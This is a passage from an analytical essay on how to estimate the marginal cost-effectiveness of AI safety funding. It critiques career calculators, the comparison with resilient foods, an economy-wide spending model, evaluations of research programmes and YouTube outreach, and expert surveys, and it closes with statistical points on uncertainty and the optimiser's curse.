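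The result also depends on whether the 7 per cent applies to a doubling of staff or, as the post describes, of total research effort. A student who graduates in 2029, with AGI expected around 2033, has 3.6 working years. Since beginners produce less, Hazem counts these as 1.7 years of average work, in a field that will have done about 15,000. That raises the total by 0.011 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent, so at a 5 per cent risk the student removes about 0.6 in a million. Hazem also assumes only a 30 per cent chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job, which leaves less than 0.2 in a million. Estimates based on the same 7 per cent can therefore differ almost thirtyfold, depending on how long the person works and who else would have done the job.

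The calculator converts the risk reduction into money by multiplying it by about 90 billion present and future lives and comparing the lives saved with GiveWell's top charities, which save a life for about $4,000. In the published result, a student would have to donate $5.1 million a year to those charities to do as much good as by going into safety research.

That figure used a 0.75 per cent risk of AI catastrophe, which Hazem attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group then pointed out that its published estimate was 25 per cent, and Hazem added a correction. Because the result is proportional to the risk, using 25 per cent would make the figure about 33 times larger. Hazem now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

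The 7 per cent figure is not based on a measurement either. Hazem says nobody has measured the effect, and the figure lies within the range that the commenter on Taylor's table offered as an example. It would also be very hard to check. If the field grew from 100 people to 1,100, the assumption implies that the risk fell by about 22 per cent. Nobody could detect a fall of that size, because the estimates of the risk that Hazem quotes run from 0.38 to 25 per cent after the correction.

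Writers on the subject disagree about whether extra work lowers or raises the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, commented that the hard part is making sure one's effect on AI is positive, because exaggerated claims of progress can do harm. Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. Hazem suggested a 90 per cent chance that a doubling cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent. The average is still a cut of 8 per cent, and at those odds the increase would have to be nine times as large as the cut to cancel it. Dickens doubted that adjusting the inputs was the right response. He would want anyone entering the field to explain why earlier work did harm and how they will avoid repeating it.

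Other calculators are designed in a way that excludes this kind of harm. *Fermi estimation of the impact you might have working on AI*, a similar online tool, assumes that progress on AGI and progress on safety are independent. Its maker calls this assumption vastly inaccurate, and a reader asked for an option in which the work backfires.

### AI safety against food for a nuclear winter

Denkenberger and colleagues used the 2015 questions to compare how much work on AI safety and work on resilient foods add to humanity's long-term prospects per dollar. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas, could keep people alive when ordinary crops fail. A full-scale nuclear war could cause such a failure by filling the upper atmosphere with smoke that blocks sunlight for 5 to 10 years.

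The paper uses a Monte Carlo model, which draws every uncertain input at random from a range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. One version takes several inputs from a survey of researchers who study global catastrophes, and the other uses the judgement of co-author Anders Sandberg. Both assume logarithmic returns and compare resilient foods with an extra dollar for AI safety after $3 billion of spending. That $3 billion corresponds to the 500 researchers at $6 million per career.

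| Money for resilient foods | Survey version: value relative to AI safety | Survey version: confidence that foods are better | Sandberg's version: value relative to AI safety | Sandberg's version: confidence that foods are better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next dollar | 400 times | 98% | 100 times | 99% |
| Average of the first $100m | 20 times | 92% | 10 times | 97% |
| The 100-millionth dollar | 6 times | 84% | 3–4 times | 93% |

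Nearly all of the fall from 400 to 6 comes from the assumed curve. People had spent less than $1 million on resilient foods for catastrophes, and under the 1/z rule the marginal return drops a hundredfold between $1 million and $100 million. The estimate of past spending is also debatable, because companies have spent money on mushrooms and gas-eating bacteria for commercial reasons. If $20 million of that counts, the 400 becomes 20. Denkenberger and colleagues reply that the first steps, such as making sure national leaders know these foods exist, cost very little and still haven't been taken.

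The effect sizes for food come from opinion. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on resilient foods, sent its survey to 32 researchers, and eight answered. Two of the eight had co-written the paper. On average, the respondents thought that a sudden 10 per cent loss of world food production would destroy 13 per cent of humanity's long-term potential, while Sandberg put the loss at 0.03 per cent. The paper discusses how the survey could be biased. In its favour, both versions of the analysis reach the same ranking, even though one of their inputs differs more than 400-fold.

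The paper also finds that reversing the result for the next dollar would take three pessimistic inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, but it varies only the inputs for food. If the risk from AI were 25 per cent, as in Samotsvety's estimate, instead of about 5.4 per cent, AI safety would be worth 4.6 times as much. The next dollar would still do far more good in resilient foods than in AI safety, but the 100-millionth dollar would do only slightly more good there in the survey version, and less in Sandberg's.

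For AI safety, the model's 5th and 95th percentiles correspond to risk reductions of 0.02 and 10 in a million from the next $1 million. This 500-fold range reflects uncertainty in the inputs, especially the effect of doubling the field's work, which the paper puts at 0.1 to 10 per cent. Cook and Corlouer's spending model gave about 40 in a million, four times the top of the range, partly because it left out safety work that its single funder didn't pay for.

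The programme that should get the next dollar may not be the one that should get the most money in total. In the survey version, the 100-millionth dollar for resilient foods does six times as much good as the 3-billionth dollar for AI safety. If returns are logarithmic, the next dollar does equal good in either programme once resilient foods have received $600 million. From there, AI safety should get five dollars for every dollar that goes to resilient foods, which keeps its total five times as large.

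In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues report 50 to 88 per cent confidence that spending about $40 million on preparing for the loss of electricity and industry, another neglected danger, is more cost-effective than spending on AI safety. They also conclude that AI safety is more important and should receive more money in total.

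### The best total for a whole economy

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks what share of national income a society should devote to the problem. He starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. He uses this as a reference point without claiming that it was the right amount. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, more than a year's GDP per head.

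In his model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk, and at the end of the period a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. If they spend x, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx),

where δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α sets how fast money removes it. In the baseline, the period lasts ten years, the risk is 1 per cent, half of it is removable, and each full year of GDP halves the removable part.

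The best policy is then to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Over ten years this adds up to 1.58 times annual GDP, which leaves 0.5^1.58, or a third, of the removable half of the risk. The total risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. If the initial risk is 0.5 per cent, the best share is 8.3 per cent of GDP, and if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it is 5.9 per cent.

These results give no weight to future generations. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They think cost-benefit analysis is the better argument for a democracy to use, because appealing to future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. In Jones's model, valuing one future generation as large as the present one raises the best share to 29.5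 per cent.

Jones's effect size is an assumption. No country has spent a year's GDP on AI safety, and he offers no evidence that doing so would remove half of the removable risk rather than a tenth. To deal with this, he runs the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, in which a year's GDP removes anything from none to 99 per cent of the removable risk. The best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 per cent across the runs. It is at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of them and zero in a third.

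A government has to choose one level of spending before it knows which inputs are right, and the level with the highest expected benefit can differ from the average of the levels that would be best in each case. With the period fixed at ten years and Jones's ranges for the other inputs, the best single choice is about 12 per cent of GDP. Spending nothing would forgo a large benefit in the cases where the money works well, and these cases carry more weight in the expected benefit than in the average of the best levels.

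Jones says he can't tell anyone exactly what the right number is (Gilson, 2026). His case for spending at least 1 per cent of GDP is more secure than any of the precise shares, but it still depends on spending being able to reduce risk substantially.

### From the best total to the next dollar

One per cent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, roughly 160 times the philanthropic funding expected for 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, the world spends far too little on AI risk. But by his approximation, the first dollar brings about $3 of benefit in the baseline, so his model doesn't imply that the next dollar is extremely valuable. If spending were a fifth as effective, the first dollar would bring 60 cents of benefit, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

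Optimal spending is zero in a third of his runs, but this result depends on the shape of the returns curve. With exponential returns, the first dollar has a limited effect, so its benefit may be worth less than a dollar. With logarithmic returns, the marginal benefit grows without limit as total spending approaches zero, so some spending is always worthwhile.

To see how much the shape matters, suppose instead that each doubling of spending cuts the risk by 7 per cent. The starting point is a 1 per cent risk and today's spending of $1.8 billion a year, and Jones's other baseline inputs stay the same.

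| | Jones's curve | 7 per cent per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Best total | 15.8% of GDP | about 6% of GDP |
| Risk removed by the next $1m | 0.00012 in a million | 0.06 in a million |

The best totals are within a factor of three of each other, but the values of the next $1 million differ almost 500-fold. The best total depends on what spending achieves at hundreds of billions of dollars a year, while the value of the next $1 million depends on what spending achieves at the current level. On Jones's curve, ten years of philanthropy at the present rate would remove only about 2 in a million of risk. The 6 per cent figure requires the same 7 per cent cut from each of about ten successive doublings, which is far beyond anything the field has experienced.

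When safety spending is more effective, the optimal total can be smaller. When Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP removes 80 per cent of the removable risk instead of 50, the first dollar does 2.3 times as much good, but the optimal share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8 to 12.5 per cent, because society reaches a low risk sooner and can stop spending earlier. A government that learned safety research was more productive than it had thought might therefore plan a smaller final budget, while a donor should be more willing to give now.

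The two questions also differ in how much they depend on the probability of catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not be guided by estimates of that probability. If that is right, it undermines Jones's totals and the comparison with resilient foods, which both need such an estimate. It matters less for a choice between two safety programmes that address the same danger. If one doubling removes 7 per cent of the risk and another removes 3 per cent, the first removes more whether the risk is 0.4 or 25 per cent. A funder making that choice needs to know the relative effects of the two programmes, which are assumed in these models, not measured.

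## Evaluations and expert rankings of actual programmes

The most detailed comparison of real AI safety programmes comes from models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned to help it set priorities. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* evaluates programmes for students, and *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) evaluates events for people who already work in machine learning. Both measure benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) instead of risk reduction, so they can rank programmes that produce technical research but don't count the benefits of policy work.

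### From participants to research years

A QARY is a year of full-time work by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work is done now, on a subject as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of making AI systems withstand inputs designed to fool them. Compared with a scientist's year, a professor's counts ten times as much, and an engineer's or doctoral student's counts a tenth as much. Research on a subject that CAIS considers ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness counts ten times as much, and research that it considers irrelevant to safety counts for nothing.

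For each participant, the model multiplies a weight for her job by a weight for her ability, then multiplies the result by the sum, over up to 60 years, of

hours × relevance × productivity × discount × chance of still working in AI.

To find the programme's counterfactual effect, it does this once with the programme and once without.

The professional evaluation begins with a hypothetical event that costs $100,000 and attracts 100 scientists. Each has a 1 per cent chance of switching from irrelevant work to adversarial robustness for the next 60 years. The expected benefit is 0.6 QARYs per person and 60 in total, or 600 QARYs per $1 million. The full models also discount research by 20 per cent for each year of delay. At that rate, 60 years of work are worth about 4.5 years today, so the event would produce 45 QARYs per $1 million.

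For the real events, much of the benefit depends on tiny changes in what people work on. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition to find trojans, which are harmful behaviours hidden in an AI model. The evaluation assumes that the scientists, professors and doctoral students who entered already spent half their time on trojans, with a relevance of 10, and half on subjects with a relevance of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. After the competition they move 2 per cent of their work to trojans, which raises the average to 5.15. If they moved only 1 per cent, the lasting benefit would halve.

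The evaluators estimated the 2 per cent figure by asking practitioners what participants worked on and how the event might have changed it, then adjusting the answers for consistency. They admit this is not a robust method for such an important number, and recommend comparing participants' research before and after an event with that of a control group.

### The results

The table combines both evaluations. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference. The two baselines are funding a scientist and funding a doctoral student, each with ten times the average ability, to study trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety.

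| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Prize for research on power-averse AI (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper NeurIPS workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
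| Baseline: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| MLSS, a summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

The social's result is about 6,000 times that of the Atlas Fellowship, mostly because it cost far less per participant. The evaluations' figures imply that the social cost less than $20 per participant, while Atlas, a ten-day programme that also awards scholarships, cost about $80,000 per student. The Atlas result is also one of the least reliable, because the model ignores the fellowship's aims besides technical research and its organisers were too busy to discuss the inputs. The evaluators tried to compensate by choosing optimistic values where they were unsure.

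### Why the social's figure doesn't apply to the next million

The figure of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million is 150 QARYs divided by $5,200 and scaled up. To achieve it, a funder would have to spend the $1 million on about 190 equally good socials, with about 58,000 attendees in total. NeurIPS takes place only once a year, and few other conferences bring together so many of the right people.

She could instead spend the million on making one social bigger. Suppose $2,600 of the social's cost goes on the event itself rather than fixed costs, and each doubling of that amount attracts 20 per cent more people of the same kind. Adding $1 million would then raise the total from 150 QARYs to about 720. That gain of about 570 QARYs is a fiftieth of what she would get at the average rate.

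The 20 per cent figure is invented, but the evaluation has a curve of this kind for each programme. The evaluators fitted the curves "very informally" to practitioners' estimates of attendance and their own intuitions. They expect a social to scale much less well than a workshop or a prize. They conclude that a funder with a sizeable budget should probably run several programmes at once, which is consistent with the rule of equal marginal values.

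In the model, a prize has diminishing returns because teams compete for the same money. The number of teams that enter depends on the award each can expect, which is the prize money divided by the number of teams. Suppose $50,000 attracts 100 teams, so each can expect $500, and the number of teams rises with the square root of the expected award. If the organisers double the prize money, the number of teams rises only to 126, because the newcomers reduce everyone's chance of winning, and each team can then expect about $794.

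Comparing the two workshops in the table gives a direct estimate of the return on extra money, because they differ only in that the real one gave $75,000 more in awards. That money bought another 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the real workshop's average of 3,300. By the evaluation's figures, a funder would do better to spend $85,000 on the cheaper workshop and the hypothetical prize, which together produce 740 QARYs, than $110,000 on the real workshop, which produces 360.

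Even the social's 150 QARYs look high. With about 300 attendees, that is half a research year per person, and the evaluators' rough count of attendees included anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. A reader who went through the code was surprised that a social could do so much. The estimate is also fragile because fixed costs take up about half the budget, so an increase in labour costs could leave no money for participants.

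### Weaker students in larger classes

Conference events are open to everyone, so each extra participant in the professional model has average ability. Some of the student programmes are selective, and in the student model a larger class brings in weaker students. At the class sizes modelled, average ability is about 1.1 for Atlas, 1 for the stipends and 0.9 for MLSS. These differences matter far less than the differences in cost.

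A commenter on *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, drawing on experience with a training programme, doubts that quality falls much as a class grows. The last person admitted should in principle be worse than the median, but it is very hard to predict how good somebody's work will be, and the programme's scholars had repeatedly done better or worse than its staff expected. If the staff can't rank applicants reliably, the next applicant in line will on average be nearly as good as those they accept, and an extra place will be worth nearly as much as the average one.

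The student evaluation partly supports this. It suggests that researchers judged by their publications might differ in ability by several orders of magnitude, but that nobody could predict such large differences among students. Extra places may therefore lose value mainly for other reasons, such as a shortage of good supervisors or jobs.

### Research today against research in eight years

Students produce most of their research years after a programme ends, so the discount reduces the value of their research more than it does for professionals. Together, the adjustments for discounting, productivity and people leaving AI reduce the results about 14-fold for the professional events, 20-fold for the student group, 50-fold for the stipends and MLSS, and 70-fold for Atlas.

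The adjustments can change the ranking. Before them, the undergraduate stipends produce 18,000 QARYs per $1 million and the Trojan Detection Challenge produces 5,500. Afterwards, the challenge is slightly ahead, with 390 to the stipends' 340.

The evaluators justify the 20 per cent rate by the growth of new research fields. If work on understanding how AI models work internally had begun a year earlier, they think that field might now have 20 per cent more researchers. They also consider 30 per cent plausible, and short timelines would also favour a higher rate. Others think the most useful safety research needs more advanced models and better concepts than exist today, in which case later research could be worth more.

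At the evaluators' discount rate, one research year today is worth as much as six done eight years from now. If research instead becomes 20 per cent more valuable each year, one research year today is worth about a quarter of a research year done eight years from now.

A single discount rate also hides the difference between scenarios. Suppose advanced AI will arrive at the end of either 2027 or 2035, with equal probability, and only research done before then counts. Leaving aside growth in the field, research in 2028 and research in 2034 are each worth half as much as research today, because both count only if AI arrives in 2035. A 20 per cent annual discount gives them weights of roughly 0.64 and 0.17 instead of 0.5. It therefore overvalues programmes that produce research just after 2027 and undervalues those that produce it in the early 2030s.

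### Questions from readers

A reader of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* asked which inputs came from evidence the programmes had gathered, such as feedback surveys, and which reflected CAIS's own views. The distinction matters most for relevance, because reasonable views about which research is useful can change a programme's result a thousandfold. The reader also asked whether CAIS had changed its programmes because of the results.

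Another reader couldn't see how paying one scientist for one year could produce 84 research years. The evaluators explained that the scientist has ten times the average ability and works on a subject with ten times the relevance, which multiplies to 100. Discounting within the year and slightly below-peak productivity reduce this to 84. For the doctoral student, they multiplied the same 100 by 0.5 for productivity, 0.1 for being a student, 5 for the number of years and about 0.5 for the discount. The result is 12.5, and more exact inputs give the published 8.7.

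A third reader then looked for the tenfold ability in the published code, found every ability setting equal to one, and asked about it. No reply is posted. The factor of ten is probably applied somewhere the reader did not look, since the evaluators' explanation reaches 84 only with it. If the factor is an error, paying a scientist would produce 17 QARYs per $1 million instead of 170, and the student group would go from slightly worse than the scientist to eight times better.

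Even if the code were correct, the factor would still be an assumption. A grantmaker who can only find scientists of average ability should use 17 as well.

### Minutes of video per dollar

Abramovitch and Austin (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, evaluated outreach. They started with YouTube because viewing figures were the easiest data to collect, and calculated

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment.

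The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and higher for viewers with more influence. Fidelity compares a minute of the video with a minute from Robert Miles, a well-known maker of AI safety videos. Alignment measures, from −1 to 1, how well the message matches the evaluator's values. Abramovitch and Austin then divided the result by the cost, including the market value of unpaid work.

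Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the average global income to watch would yield about 10 minutes per dollar, and promoting videos on YouTube would yield about 8.

The weights account for much of the advantage. Miles's channel had about 31.6 million viewer-minutes for an estimated $1 million, or 32 per dollar. An audience weight of 12 raises this to about 380. With a weight of 4, which the channel Rational Animations received, it would be about 126. Abramovitch asked around 50 people about AI safety creators and chose the high weight because they all mentioned Miles first. Michaël Trazzi, whose own channels were in the ranking, objected that Miles comes to mind first because he was the earliest.

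Trazzi also disputed the data. The study credited his short clips with 18 adjusted minutes per dollar, but he said it had understated their viewing time tenfold and counted $24,000 of costs when his grant covered only $8,000 of work. His figures gave 389 adjusted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch defended the higher costs and thought they should be $26,000, because Trazzi had made clips for weeks before the grant began. If Trazzi is right about the viewing time and Abramovitch about the costs, the result is about 120.

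Viewer-minutes also favour long videos. In the discussion, Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, although the second option produces more viewer-minutes (240 million against 200 million). When Dickens ranked the channels by views per dollar, Trazzi's clips came first with 217, and the next channel had 36. Abramovitch replied that people rarely act on a clip of a minute or less. Viewer-minutes can't resolve this disagreement because they don't measure what viewers do afterwards.

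In an informal poll, three people told Abramovitch they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos, which is the study's best evidence of an outcome. If the channel had achieved nothing else, each career would have cost about $330,000. But the poll would have missed most such people, and some of the three might have joined the field anyway.

Abramovitch and Austin say that they measured average cost-effectiveness and that a marginal measure would probably be better. The two can differ greatly because they subtracted income from costs. They estimated that the podcast Cognitive Revolution cost $750,000 and earned $500,000 from sponsors and advertising, and they divided its minutes by the remaining $250,000, which tripled its score. A channel that covered all its costs would have an infinite score, even though a donation to it might add no viewers.

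### Asking experts about the next $10 million

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, collected ratings of 105 areas of technical research from 53 specialists. Respondents rated each area they knew from 1 to 5 on two statements: that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (importance), and that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). The survey ranks areas by the product of the two average ratings.

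| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new capabilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.3 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.7 |
| Detecting hidden capabilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.6 |
| Protecting the software supply chain | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.7 |
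| Access control for AI systems | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.1 |

The tractability question is about what additional money would achieve, which is close to a marginal question. But the product isn't a marginal return, because the ratings measure how strongly people agree with a statement. An area that would prevent ten times as much harm as another can receive the same rating of 5. The survey also defines severe harm as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, far below the catastrophes in the earlier models, so a funder who cares mainly about extinction could accept every rating and still need a different ranking.

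Only three people rated the importance of the top area. If a fourth had given it a 3, its product would have fallen to 19.1 and it would have tied for fourth place. Different people also rated different areas, so a few generous raters can raise the scores of a whole subject. O'Brien and colleagues are encouraged that 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable. This is weak evidence, because they had asked respondents to rate the fields they knew best, and specialists may favour their own work.

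Experts in the survey considered several kinds of security work very important but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. This fits the S-shaped curve, on which early spending achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes for such work, lasting two to five years, but they didn't ask what $100 million would achieve, so the ratings can't show where returns start to improve.

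Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* lists the most important priorities separately from the most cost-effective ones. The AI security company wrote the agenda with RAND, an American research organisation, and drew on more than 20 experts. The cost-effective priorities include shared resources, assessment methods and incident response practices. The most important tend to need governments, large partnerships or deep technical research, and many are among the hardest to carry out. Two lists are more useful to a funder than one combined score, because a small donor and a government can each choose from the list that suits their budget.

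Other surveys rank dangers instead of programmes. Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, reports a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. They judged that, if current practices continue, 18 of the 24 each have a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. These judgements help estimate the size of each risk, but a funder would still need to know how much her money could reduce it.

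None of these surveys distinguishes between early and late arrival of advanced AI. O'Brien and colleagues' two-year limit favours work that produces results soon, but the limit is the same whether someone expects advanced AI next year or in 2050. The responses to their survey date from December 2024 to March 2025. Funding has grown since then, so another $10 million would now add to much more existing work.

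### A reviewer's search for gaps

In his review for Rethink Priorities, Dickens set out to find neglected work across the whole field. He spent three months on the review but only an hour on some large topics, and he narrowed the search early to two areas: advocacy about existential risk, and making advanced AI go well for animals. His four leading ideas were talking to policymakers about existential risk, drafting legislation, persuading companies to train models that treat animals better, and planning for animal welfare after transformative AI.

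Dickens's argument for the work on animals shows how a funder can estimate marginal value from neglect. He supposes a 20 per cent chance that AI aligned with human goals would still be bad for animals. The review's summary puts work on this problem at less than 5 per cent of AI safety resources. If the problem is a fifth as large as AI safety and receives a twentieth of the resources, the 1/z rule makes an extra dollar four times as valuable there. This assumes that a bad outcome for animals is equal in scale to the catastrophe that AI safety is meant to prevent, and that doubling either effort would solve the same share of its problem. Neither assumption is secure, and Dickens presents the argument as an extremely basic case.

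Unlike the surveys, the review considers timing, and it favours advocacy partly because policy research may take too long. It also uses some evidence about results. Dickens had studied protests and found that peaceful ones increased public support, so he thinks milder advocacy is unlikely to backfire, though he acknowledges that he has no direct evidence on it. He is also encouraged by SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the legislature passed but the governor vetoed. Neither piece of evidence shows how much another dollar would change the chance of a law.

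### How large funders compare grants

Coefficient Giving aims for its grants to meet a minimum standard, or bar, of $2,000 of social value per dollar, which it equates roughly with a year of healthy life for every $50. A funder who supports everything above the bar and nothing below it roughly follows the rule of equal marginal values.

This unit suits grants with measurable effects on health or income. A grantmaker applying it to AI safety would first need to estimate how much a grant reduces risk. If a catastrophe would take 40 healthy years from each of 8 billion people, a $1 million grant would have to reduce its probability by about 6 in 100 million to reach the bar, even if future generations were given no weight.

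Staff time is another limit. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving is moving towards strategy work and headhunting, which take far more staff time per dollar than its other ways of giving. To make room, it closed a call for proposals that it would have liked to keep open. A funder short of staff time has to consider the good done per hour as well as per dollar. Suppose a $2 million grant takes 100 hours to assess and does 20 units of good, while a $50,000 grant takes 50 hours and does 2 units. The small grant does four times as much good per dollar, but the large one does five times as much per hour. A busy funder could therefore decline something like the NeurIPS social even if it doesn't doubt the return per dollar.

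Longview Philanthropy advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Its staff say they look for the best opportunities for a marginal donor and use cost-effectiveness estimates, though with a different method from GiveWell's. Focusing on the marginal donor is right, but outsiders can't check Longview's conclusions unless it publishes them.

### What donors still lack

Donors to global health can read GiveWell's estimates, change the assumptions and see how the ranking changes. Trazzi (2025) asked for similar estimates for AI safety in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, such as that $10 million for a given organisation would reduce extinction risk by 0.01 to 0.1 per cent by 2035. Even the lower figure would be very optimistic, since it equals the top of the range that Denkenberger and colleagues' model gave for AI safety.

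Dickens answered that no such organisation exists and that nobody could produce these estimates with anything like GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, and Nuño Sempere made some in 2021, but readers would disagree about the inputs, and small differences in them would greatly change the results. Dickens still thinks people should make more rough estimates.

Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at what is now Coefficient Giving and had earlier worked at GiveWell, pointed out that estimates in AI safety go out of date quickly. A research area can fall out of favour within a few years, and an organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on studies that took eight years. She also thought AI safety estimates were less worth producing because relatively few small and medium-sized donors would respond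 to them.

Incentives also discourage public evaluations. Abramovitch's co-author, speaking for Manifund, said that the large funders will have money whether or not they publish their analyses, while publishing exposes them to criticism. People in a small field also hesitate to criticise one another in public. Another obstacle is the amount of work involved. *GiveWell for AI safety lessons learned in a week* describes an attempt to evaluate extra donations to AI safety non-profits, of which it found more than 50. It warns that its conclusions, reached after about 20 hours' work, would probably have been quite different after 100 hours.

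Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested a more modest format in which an evaluator would state a set of assumptions and estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if they were true. Donors who disagree about timelines could then use the estimates that match their own assumptions. This would provide the marginal estimates for each scenario that the published evaluations lack, though somebody would still have to check them against results.

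In April 2026 a reader asked whether Manifund had published anything since. Manifund had produced the YouTube study and was not preparing anything else like it.

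## How far a ranking survives errors in the estimates

Most of the inputs in these comparisons are guesses, and one that is wrong by a factor of three can change how programmes rank. A funder can work out how much these errors should change her ranking, even though she can't remove them.

### Sampling all the inputs together

Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter, but several are usually wrong at once. A Monte Carlo model, like the one Denkenberger and colleagues used for resilient foods, therefore draws all the inputs at random, thousands of times. To compare programmes, it should calculate each one's value from the same draws and then average the results.

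Suppose a programme's value is the product of three independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 on a log10 scale. The five estimates of total work that Cotton-Barratt collected in 2015 have about this spread. The product then has a standard deviation of √3 × 0.5 = 0.87, and the middle 90 per cent of results covers a 700-fold range.

The mean of these results is far above the median. If they follow a bell curve on the log10 scale with standard deviation s, the mean is about 10^(1.15 s²) times the median, which is 7.3 times here. The top 1 per cent of draws supplies 37 per cent of the mean, so a funder who ruled those draws out would cut the programme's estimated value by more than a third. A funder who wants to do the most expected good should still use the mean, but it depends heavily on the extreme cases she knows least about.

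For the same reason, she shouldn't rank programmes by how often each comes first. Suppose one programme is always worth 2, while another has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth 20. The second comes first in only 10 per cent of draws, but its mean value is higher, at 2.9.

Correlations between inputs make the tail longer or shorter. If advanced AI resembles today's systems, current research will be more relevant, and doubling it will probably also achieve more, because researchers can test their ideas on similar systems. A model that draws these two inputs independently will too rarely draw high values for both. The table shows the effect on the three-input product.

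| Correlation between each pair of inputs | Mean, as a multiple of the median | Share of the mean from the top 5% of draws |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 2.7 | 41% |
| 0 | 7.3 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 53 | 88% |

Programmes can share inputs too. Suppose the median value of research is twice that of policy, and both are proportional to the total risk from AI, which has a standard deviation of 1 on the log10 scale. Each also has its own error, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the model uses the same draw of the risk for both programmes, research ranks higher 76 per cent of the time. If it draws the risk separately for each, the figure drops to 58 per cent, which makes the ranking look much less secure than it is.

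### The optimiser's curse

Choosing the best-looking programme introduces another error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is on average worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its estimate is too high, and usually both. If ten programmes are all worthless and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking one will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average.

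The simulation in the original paper contained an error. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction replaced the figures for the expected disappointment but kept the finding that it is smaller when the true values are further apart.

The curse also affects plans that depend on the scenario. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes a decision tree in which chance selects a situation and the decision-maker then picks the option with the higher estimated payoff. Each choice may be the best available, but averaging the winning estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. A funder who picked the best-looking programme for each AI scenario and averaged their estimated values would overestimate her plan's value.

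Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. The funder starts with a prior, a distribution for how good programmes generally are, and moves each estimate towards it according to how unreliable the estimate is. Suppose the true values of programmes have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log10 scale, and errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. One programme seems to be 100 times as good as the typical one, which is 2 on that scale. Its estimate gets a weight of

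0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2.

The adjusted figure is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the programme's median value is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times the typical one.

The adjustment is this large because only about one programme in 30,000 is actually 100 times as good as the typical one, while one in 27 will have an estimate that high. A programme with such an estimate still has a 19 per cent chance of being worse than typical. Its mean value is higher than its median, at 4.3 times the value of the typical programme, but the mean across all programmes is 1.9 times the typical value. A programme that appears 100 times as good as the typical one is therefore expected to be only a little over twice as good as the average one.

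| Standard deviation of the error (log10) | Weight on the estimate | Median value of a programme estimated at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 40 |
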